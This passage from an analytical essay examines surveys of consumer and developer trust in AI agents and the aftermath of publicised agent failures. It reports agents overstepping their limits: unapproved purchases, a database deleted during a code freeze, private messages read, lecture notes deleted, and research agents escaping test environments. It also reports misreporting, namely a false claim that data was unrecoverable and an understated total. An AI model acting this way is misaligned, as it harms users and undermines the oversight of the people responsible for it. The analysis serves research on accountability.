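| Carry out an instruction, such as renewing a subscription | 74% would allow it | Wright and colleagues |
| Choose a product, with the user approving payment | 32% would allow it | Wright and colleagues |
| Choose and buy within set limits, without approval | 9% would allow it | Wright and colleagues |
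| Handle payments | 24% are comfortable | EMARKETER |
| Use the user's credit card for a purchase the user requested | 50% are uncomfortable | Bacudo |
| Negotiate the price of a major purchase without oversight | 28% would allow it | YouGov |
| Answer calls and messages without oversight | 28% would allow it | YouGov |
| Decide a child's medical treatment without oversight | 58% of parents definitely wouldn't allow it | YouGov |

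The surveys' questions and samples differ too much for small gaps between their results to be meaningful. The drop from 74% to 9% is more informative because it comes from a single survey. People are much less willing to use an agent once it can commit their money without asking. Even for recurring services such as insurance and phone contracts, where Accenture's respondents were most open to agents, only 12.5% would let one buy by itself.

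This reluctance needn't come from experience of failures. Approving a payment takes seconds and can prevent an expensive mistake, so even someone who expects an agent to be right 99 times in 100 might want to approve each one. People also seem to mind AI less when it leaves the decision to them. In YouGov's survey, 46% of parents said they would let AI monitor their child's phone and alert them to problems.

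People may also have different products in mind when they answer. According to Bacudo, 68% of SEON's respondents said they used an AI agent at least weekly for a personal task. That is hard to reconcile with Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February. Only 49% of them used chatbots, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), and 66% thought they interacted with AI of any kind at least several times a week. Agents have spread since then, but many of SEON's respondents probably counted chatbots or voice assistants as agents. If so, their views on letting an agent use their card are partly guesses about a product they haven't tried.

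### Trusting an agent more than a best friend

In Accenture's survey, Wright and colleagues report that only 9% of consumers would let an AI agent buy something without their approval. The survey is better known for finding that 74% would trust an agent to shop for them more than they would trust their best friend.

Both figures can be right, because a comparison doesn't measure how much people trust either side. Few people ask their best friend to choose their car insurance. Someone who wouldn't give a credit card to a friend or an agent may still think the agent would find a better price.

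News outlets changed the finding when they retold it. The Diplomat Bucharest's *Accenture study* (2026) reported that 74% of consumers were "ready to let an AI agent shop on their behalf", and also said that they would trust an agent more than a friend's recommendation. *Are we finally starting to trust agents?* (Hale, 2026) described the 9% who would allow autonomous purchases as "already" trusting agents to complete them, and said that trust "continues to rise". Accenture asked a hypothetical question once, so its result can't show that people already trust agents to complete purchases or that trust is rising.

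PYMNTS, a publisher that covers the payments industry, ran two quite different headlines within months. *70% of Consumers Say Yes to AI Agents for Shopping* drew on a survey of 2,299 American adults for a January 2026 report. *Consumers Want AI to Shop With Them, Not for Them*, published in June 2026, drew on a May survey in which people welcomed help comparing products but wanted human oversight of payments and irreversible decisions. Consumers may have become more cautious in between, but the different survey questions are a likelier explanation.

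Survey results also depend on who is counted. PYMNTS (2026) reported in January that 49% of "interested consumers" would delegate both routine and large purchases to an agent. If, hypothetically, 60% of adults were interested and nobody else would delegate, the share of all adults would be 29%.

The sponsors of these surveys have opposing commercial interests. Accenture advises companies on preparing for shopping agents, and it writes in its report, "Consumers are ready. Systems are not." SEON benefits if businesses think their customers are afraid of fraud. Yet both surveys found considerable reluctance to let agents handle money. Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, reports a similar result from Europe, where most people were comfortable with AI advice but not ready to give an agent control of their money. This agreement makes the reluctance more believable than any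 single survey's headline result would.

Accenture's report also claims that consumers who delegate to an agent have "not lowered their standards" but raised them. If true, this would be evidence against growing tolerance, but a survey of willingness to delegate can't establish it. To show that standards rose, Accenture would have had to ask the same consumers what they expected of a shop or an agent before they began delegating.

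### Developers use AI more without trusting it more

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked developers every year since 2023 whether they use AI tools and how they feel about them. Until 2025 it also asked how much they trusted the accuracy of the output.

| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | Favourable towards using them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
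| 2023 | 44% | 42% | — | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 30% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 (reworded) | 83% | — | — | 62% |

The 2023 trust figure comes from TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey*, and the 2026 usage figure from Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust*. All other figures come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey*, *Developer Survey 2025* and *Developer Survey 2026*.

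The gap between use of AI and trust in it seems to have widened in 2025. Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that "adoption has moved faster than confidence". His company has a commercial interest in that finding because it sells verified technical knowledge as a way to make AI more trustworthy.

Much of the fall in trust may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question about using AI, but only 37,302 answered the question about trusting it, which is close to the number who used AI. In 2025 nearly everyone answered both, including the 21.5% who didn't use AI. If none of these non-users trusted AI's accuracy, then the 32.7% of respondents who did were all users and made up 42% of users, almost the same as the year before. If all the non-users also distrusted AI, distrust among users was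 31%, compared with 30% in 2024.

That is the extreme case. If instead 10% of non-users trusted AI and 70% distrusted it, trust among users would have fallen from 43% to 39%, and distrust would have risen from 30% to 39%. The drop in favourable views has the same problem, because in 2024 Stack Overflow seems to have asked that question only of people who used AI or planned to.

The series is therefore weak evidence that users lost trust, but good evidence that use grew without trust growing. This fits with people continuing to use tools they expect to make mistakes. In the 2025 survey, 66% of developers said they had run into AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite". However, the people who started using AI in 2025 may have been more sceptical than the early adopters, which would hold down average trust even if nobody's opinion changed.

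In 2026 Stack Overflow replaced the question about accuracy with one about when developers trust AI's output:

- 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it;
- 16% trusted it for many tasks but not important work decisions;
- 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only;
- 12% didn't trust it for most tasks;
- 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

Stack Overflow's 2026 figure for trust in AI, 87%, doesn't measure the same thing as its 2025 figure, though it called the result "a huge increase from 31% last year". The 87% adds up everyone with some degree of trust, including those who trust AI when they can check it. A developer who somewhat distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could truthfully have chosen that answer in 2026 without having changed their mind.

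The new answers are more useful for understanding supervision. Developers' most common condition for trusting AI was being able to check its work, so most didn't say they had stopped caring about errors. They may not check it in practice, though, given how many permission prompts coding-agent users approve.

Developers may be giving agents more responsibility, though. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share using agents rose from 31% in 2025 to 59% in a smaller survey in April 2026. In 2024, 4.5% of those who described their AI use had AI help with deployment and monitoring, where a mistake can disrupt a live service. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 20% used AI to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live services. The 2026 category is broader and the tools have improved, so the increase isn't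 clear evidence that developers have lowered their standards.

All these surveys rely on volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. As developers ask AI more of their questions, the people who still visit the site may become less typical of developers.

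### Why worry about AI doesn't measure tolerance

Both use of AI and concern about it have grown among the general public. Pew Research Center (2026) found that the share of Americans who say they interact with AI "several times a day" or more rose from 22% in February 2024 to 36% in February 2026. SSRS's *Young adults concerned about AI* reports that the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of American adults held that view.

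These trends count against the idea that familiarity makes people relaxed about AI in general, but they are weak evidence about how people react to agent failures. Someone may think AI is developing too fast because it works well enough to threaten their job, and might be reassured when an agent botches a hotel booking. Someone else may worry about fake videos but forgive an agent's mistakes. Similarly, drivers became more comfortable with partial automation but less comfortable with robotaxis.

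Agents are also a small part of what most people think of as AI. When Pew asked an open-ended question about AI in February 2026, fewer than 1% of respondents mentioned agents.

### Who should pay when an agent gets it wrong

SEON asked people who should take responsibility for a fraudulent transaction that an AI agent had completed, one of the few survey questions about the standard people hold the makers of agents to. Among those with an opinion, 65% chose the company behind the agent, 14% themselves, 11% the merchant and 10% the bank or card provider.

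SEON left out people who answered "not sure", and Bacudo doesn't report how many did. If they were 30% of the sample, about 46% of all respondents would hold the agent's company responsible, which would still be by far the most popular choice.

So the spread of agents hasn't led most people with an opinion to excuse their makers, at least for fraud. But fraud involves a criminal, and people might judge an agent's own mistake less harshly. The survey question also didn't involve a careless user. As in the car-crash experiments, people might blame the company less if the user had approved the payment without reading the details.

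SEON also asked what would increase people's trust in agents. Half chose human support when something goes wrong, and 42% chose the ability to reverse mistakes. Many people therefore seem to expect some failures and want help recovering from them. Another 23% said that nothing would increase their trust.

Advertising researchers have come closest to asking what people do after an agent fails. According to MediaPost's *Horizon* (2026), the media agency Horizon Media found that a bad experience with an automated purchase puts customers' loyalty to a brand at risk, which the agency calls a "trust tax". If customers punish the brand for an agent's mistake, the agent's maker may escape some of the consequences. But this finding doesn't show whether people would use the agent again, check it more closely or ask for their money back.

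### What a single survey can't show

Frequent AI users are far more willing to let AI act alone. In YouGov's survey, 52% of people who used AI at least daily said they would let it negotiate a major purchase without oversight, compared with 8% of people who never used it. Using AI may have made people more willing, or willing people may have been more likely to use it. Age could also contribute to the gap, since SEON found that 65% of baby boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their card, compared with 34% of millennials.

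Among developers surveyed in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly AI users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Daily use may build trust, or distrust may keep people from using AI every day.

Repeating YouGov's question as AI spreads would help separate these explanations. Suppose 20% of people use AI daily, and 52% of them and 22% of everyone else would let it negotiate, which makes the overall figure 28%. Now suppose the share of daily users doubles to 40%. If daily use itself makes people willing, the overall figure should rise to about 34%. If it has no effect and the new daily users are typical of people who hadn't used AI daily, the overall figure should stay at 28%, while the figure among daily users should fall to 37%. The difference between 28% and 34% would be barely detectable with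 two polls of YouGov's size, so a larger sample would be better.

Even a clear rise wouldn't show that failures had caused it, because agents are improving too. To find out what failures do, researchers need to question the same people repeatedly, including those who stop using agents. Every six months, they could describe the same incident in the same words: an agent books a hotel room for the wrong dates, although its user gave it the right ones, and the user loses US$200. They could then ask:

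1. Out of 100 bookings like this, how many would you expect an agent to get wrong?
2. Who should bear the cost?
3. Should the agent have had to ask for approval before paying?
4. Would you let an agent book a hotel for you, and would you check the dates?

They would then ask whether an agent had done something unwanted since the last survey, what the person had lost as a result, and whether the person had then carried on as before, checked the agent more, asked for compensation or stopped using it. Asking about unwanted actions last would keep a bad memory from affecting the other answers.

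The first question measures expectations, the second and third measure standards, and the fourth covers use and supervision. If failures make people more tolerant, people whose agents failed between two surveys should become more willing to let the user bear the cost than similar people whose agents didn't fail. The comparison would have to match people on how much they use agents, because heavy users encounter more failures. In a panel of 5,000 people, 500 of whom had experienced a failure, a gap of more than about five percentage points would be unlikely to be chance.

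Pew could add these questions without recruiting a new panel, because its February and June 2026 surveys both drew on the American Trends Panel, whose members answer its surveys repeatedly.

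## What happened after publicised agent failures

After a publicised agent failure, it is sometimes possible to see what the agent's user, its maker and the authorities actually did, whereas surveys only record what people say they would do. In the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026, there is little sign that people stopped using agents. Officials mostly did not intervene until a failure seemed to threaten the private data of millions of people.

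### An unwanted grocery order

In a column in the NZ Herald, Geoffrey Fowler wrote that he had asked OpenAI's Operator only to find cheap eggs, but it bought some. The agent found a dozen for US$5.99 at a shop with a US$20 minimum order, then switched to the delivery service Instacart and chose eggs at US$13.19. Delivery, fees and a tip more than doubled the price. Fowler had logged in to his grocery accounts so that the agent could compare prices, without thinking about the credit cards saved in them. He learned of the purchase from an alert on his phone. The agent reported a total of US$19.68, about US$12 too low.

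OpenAI admitted that Operator had fallen short of its safeguards and promised stricter confirmation requirements. It also said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that Fowler wasn't the only person affected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* records the purchase, but there is no public sign that any regulator acted on it.

No public figures show whether people used Operator less afterwards. It was a preview for subscribers paying US$200 a month, so its users were probably unusually keen on AI. In December 2025, ten months after the egg purchase, OpenAI (2025) announced that people could fill and pay for an Instacart basket without leaving ChatGPT. The failure had not deterred either company from selling groceries through AI.

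OpenAI kept the rule that Operator broke, though, and tried to make the product follow it. AARP, the American organisation for older people, recalled the egg incident when it described ChatGPT's later agent mode, which asks for permission before making a purchase or sending an email.

### A customer who came back within days

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, whose AI agent builds software from plain-language instructions. He had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent nevertheless deleted a live database covering more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It also sent Lemkin a false message that he could not restore the data, which he then recovered himself.

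Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered Lemkin a refund. The company began separating test databases from live ones, improved its tools for undoing changes and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not edit the code.

Lemkin's reaction changed quickly. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes him saying he would "never trust @Replit again". But on July 20 he praised the company's fixes as "mega improvements" (SFist, 2025). Two days later he wrote that he was "not even a fan" of the company but would keep using the app, partly because he already knew how it worked. Later posts on SaaStr call him "a mass convert" who had built more than 12 apps with AI. By 2026 his business had three people and more than 21 agents, according to SaaStr.

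His use of agents therefore grew after a serious failure. He also became more careful, at least in what he said. He warned others to find out exactly what data an agent can touch, "because they will touch it", and told Fortune that next time he would challenge an agent's claim that data was gone.

Lemkin's standard is harder to judge. He told Fortune that AI systems' lying is "as much a feature as a bug", which sounds as if he was excusing a fault he had condemned days earlier. But he had recovered his data, been offered a refund and seen Replit fix the problem over a weekend. A customer who had permanently lost their data and received no response might have been far less forgiving. Lemkin also had reasons to stay on good terms with Replit, since he later gave a talk there and its executives came to his conference.

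Replit's annualised revenue, which projects current revenue over a full year, also grew. *Replit at $106M ARR*, by the research firm Sacra, estimates it at US$16 million at the end of 2024 and US$106 million in June 2025, just before the deletion. *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) puts it at US$300 million at the end of 2025 and US$525 million in April 2026.

These estimates imply growth of about 37% a month in the half-year before the incident, 19% a month in the half-year after it and 15% a month in early 2026. Fast-growing companies usually slow down as they get bigger, so the slowdown may not reflect a backlash. Much of the fivefold rise since June 2025 may have come from people who had never heard of Lemkin, so it isn't clear evidence of tolerance either. A growing total can also hide departures. Sacra estimates that Replit went from 15,000 to 175,000 paying customers in about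 a year. If 20,000 of them had quit over the incident and 200,000 new ones had joined, the total would still have doubled.

Replit's fixes did not help users of other products. Nine months later, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding tool Cursor had wiped a different company's database in nine seconds and then produced an apology. The headline closely resembled Fortune's about Replit, so this kind of failure was still newsworthy.

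### An agent that reached private messages

Meta released its agent Muse in September 2026 and promoted it to the billions of people who use Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on November 18, describes more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted behaviour, many from a group where Meta's employees report problems. One employee was chatting with Muse about fishing conditions when it added two bank balances that weren't his. Another got a reminder to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service that she didn't remember giving Muse permission to read. A third said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

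Meta called these isolated incidents. It said that Muse had made up many of the messages that looked like other people's data, and that the company had already dealt with them. Reuters could not establish whether the bank balances were real. But its reporters, working with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research group, found that Muse could still read Signal messages on an Android phone and a Mac. It used permissions granted during setup, such as access to notifications, in ways that users might not expect.

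*'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Jason Ma, 2026) also reports Meta's reply that Android users must opt in to notification access and Mac users must confirm access twice. Even if this is true, a person can agree to a setting without realising what it allows. The employees who complained work for an AI company and were alarmed despite their familiarity with the technology.

Demand for Muse was strong before the Reuters report. People had downloaded it more than ten million times, and Meta had disclosed that about a quarter of those who set up an account came back each day. Both figures appeared in the report, so they can't show how users reacted to it. They also don't show how many of the other three-quarters had left for good, or why.

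Press reactions were mixed. AP's *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (October 2026) said that many people had quickly welcomed agents and raved about them. TechRadar's *Meta Muse AI caught snooping through messages without permission* called Muse's behaviour "exactly why I'm not ready" to hand over more to agents.

Other companies tightened their rules. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* (2026) reported in October that American banks were blocking outside agents from customer accounts, even when customers had given the agents their login details. The banks were also exploring more controlled forms of access. Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site. Apple changed its operating system in November to give people more control over agents' use of their data, after an Inc. columnist accused Muse of reading chats on his Mac. These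 companies are protecting themselves as well as their customers. Amazon, for example, may not want another company's agent to come between it and its shoppers.

Officials also acted quickly. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026) reported on November 24 that Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, was leading a multistate investigation into whether Muse had profiled users and exposed their data. Meta has 30 days to answer a formal demand for information, according to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy*.

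Muse went on sale in Britain the same day, and three regulators issued warnings within hours (Faisal, 2026, *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*). The head of the privacy regulator said companies must build privacy into consumer agents "from the outset". The regulators' joint forum had written to ministers about personal agents eight days earlier, before the Reuters report came out, so the report can't be the only reason for their concern.

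These investigations are not rules and may lead to no action. Still, American officials opened one into Muse about two months after its release, whereas they took more than seven years to force a broad change to Tesla's Autopilot. Most state attorneys general are elected, so Knudsen may have thought voters would approve, but that is weak evidence of what voters think.

### Why some failures drew a response

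A second consumer case from November 2026 had a very different aftermath. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, used Anthropic's Claude to renumber some pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox and told the story publicly to warn others.

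| Failure | Known harm | What changed | Use afterwards | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator buys eggs | US$31 spent | OpenAI promised stricter confirmation | Unknown | None known |
| Replit's agent deletes a database | Lost time; data recovered | Replit separated test data from live data | Lemkin returned; estimated revenue grew | None known |
| Muse reaches private messages | An unwanted booking; possible exposure of private data | Meta said it had dealt with hallucinations; Apple added controls | Strong before the report, unknown since | State investigation; UK warnings |
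| Claude deletes lecture notes | Lost time; files recovered | None known | Unknown | None known |

Officials responded to the failure that could affect the most people, even though nobody had proved that Muse exposed anyone's bank details. In the other three cases, one person bore most of the harm and could recover or absorb it. Regulators may consider a failure involving a box of eggs too minor to investigate, so their silence doesn't mean that the public found it acceptable.

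The pattern still fits part of the tolerance chain. Small failures that affect one user at a time create little pressure for new rules, even when there are many of them. If Muse's problems had emerged through scattered customer service complaints instead of a single investigation, they might have had no more effect than the eggs did.

### Agents that got out of tests

The most serious incidents of 2026 occurred outside consumer products. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described new controls, including a ban on live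 internet access during this training.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. The Commission may have trouble making a case. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers such testing.

These responses show that a developer will sometimes stop work after a failure, and that regulators are taking an interest in what happens before an agent goes on sale. They show very little about public tolerance, because no customer had chosen these agents, supervised them or been able to stop using them, and the organisations whose systems the agents entered were bystanders.

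The incidents could still affect how people treat ordinary agents. Longoni and colleagues found that people who read about one algorithm's error expect errors from other algorithms, so news of an escaped research model might make someone reluctant to let an agent book a holiday. To test this, researchers would have to survey people before and after such news and check that they had heard it.

### Approval stops being the default

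A norm can also change without a famous failure. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action and blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user. Approval prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and users can choose to keep them on throughout.

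Anthropic argues that human approval had largely stopped working. In its study, paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. Users were also bypassing the approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed almost any command. On this view, Anthropic raised its standard for safety by replacing a largely ineffective safeguard with one that works.

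The change also fits a less comforting explanation, that letting agents act unsupervised became normal because people found supervision tedious. Users skipped the prompts, nothing terrible happened to most of them, and Anthropic then made skipping them official. This resembles the normalization of deviance, except that Anthropic tested a replacement before dropping the old rule. Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. It says auto mode lets the agent work alone for longer, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more code changes.

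The evidence favours Anthropic's argument for coding, but it is weaker for other tasks. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, although the published data came only from Claude Code. Programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work, so they can undo many mistakes, but users can't unsend an email that an agent has sent. People may also read a prompt about an email to their boss more carefully than their fiftieth prompt about a line of code. Without a similar study of ordinary tasks, it is hard to know whether human approval had stopped working there too.

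Under either account, users may have tired of the prompts without becoming more tolerant of failures. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Auto mode may affect tolerance later by hiding near misses. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. The check blocked it and asked the user what to do. After a block, if the agent instead finds another route by itself, the user may never learn what it nearly did. People would then have fewer reasons to stay alert, and a failure that got through would surprise them more.

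### Who bears the loss

A good place to look for a change in standards is in terms of service and court rulings, because they directly assign losses. Muse's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does, according to Paul, and Meta warns new users that the agent may make mistakes. Under those terms, a user whose agent books a non-refundable Airbnb stay has to pay for it unless Meta chooses to help or a court refuses to apply them.

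In SEON's survey, most people with an opinion would hold the agent's company responsible for fraud, so most people seem to disagree with Meta about who should pay. Ten million downloads don't show that users agree with Meta, because people accept terms of service in order to use a product, and few read them.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) describes the best-known ruling, which concerns Air Canada's chatbot. Jake Moffatt relied on wrong information from the chatbot about bereavement fares. When the airline refused to honour it, he took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" for which it wasn't responsible. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812.

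The same reasoning would probably cover an airline's own agent that cancelled the wrong booking. It is less helpful to people who use their own agents. If Muse books the wrong flight, the airline has done nothing wrong, and the user has to argue with Meta about terms that Meta wrote. Medsker and Virmani also point out that Moffatt's case was unusually simple, with one victim, one cause, a clear loss and a tribunal that could hear it. In August 2026, their example of accountability working was still a two-year-old case about a chatbot that had only given advice.

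Companies can also shift blame without going to court. When Amazon's coding agent Kiro was asked to fix a defect, it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing an outage of about thirteen hours. Amazon blamed this on "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Its rule that two people must approve such changes covered human engineers but not the agent. Drawing on Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, Medsker and Virmani argue that approval steps often do more to protect a company from liability than to prevent harm.

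If they are right, auto mode could make it easier to hold makers responsible, as with driverless cars, because a company can't blame a user's careless click if it never asked for one. But the company could still blame the user for choosing the settings or giving the agent too much access, as Amazon did.

Lawmakers have not consistently moved towards stricter liability. The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on civil liability for AI, which Medsker and Virmani see as part of a wider retreat from regulation. Like the Florida bill on driving systems, the withdrawal doesn't show that the public has become more forgiving.

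### What famous failures leave out

Famous failures tend to be dramatic. The Tom's Hardware headline *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of a finished season. A missed discount or a badly worded email doesn't make the news, and the user may not even notice it. Yet if people get used to failures at all, they probably do so through small ones like these. Mittal and colleagues' survey suggested that even frequent users easily forget such failures.

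The number of news stories is also a poor measure of either failures or tolerance. Suppose that agents carry out 100 million tasks a week, 1% go wrong, and one failure in 100,000 becomes a news story. There will be ten stories a week. If agents become twice as reliable and people use them twice as much, there will still be ten. If editors then lose interest and run half as many, there will be five, although users experience as many failures as before.

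Well-known victims also get better treatment. Lemkin had a large audience, and Replit's chief executive answered him in public within days. Fowler was a newspaper columnist, and OpenAI gave him an explanation and a promise. An ordinary customer may get only an automated reply. Famous cases therefore make companies look more responsive than they usually are. They may also make users look more forgiving, since people are more likely to return to a company that has put things right.

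Continued growth is also hard to interpret because agents have improved, though unevenly. Rabanser and colleagues found moderate reliability gains on customer-service tasks but hardly any on general assistant tasks. Some customers may therefore have stayed because agents could do more for them, even when the agents were not much more dependable.

Companies could answer some of these questions with records they already hold. Replit, for example, could compare customers whose agent had just deleted something with similar customers whose agent had not, and count how many in each group were still paying three months later. It could also check whether those who stayed gave the agent less access than before. This would show how ordinary customers used and supervised the agent, including those who left without complaining, but Replit would still have to ask customers what they thought it owed them.
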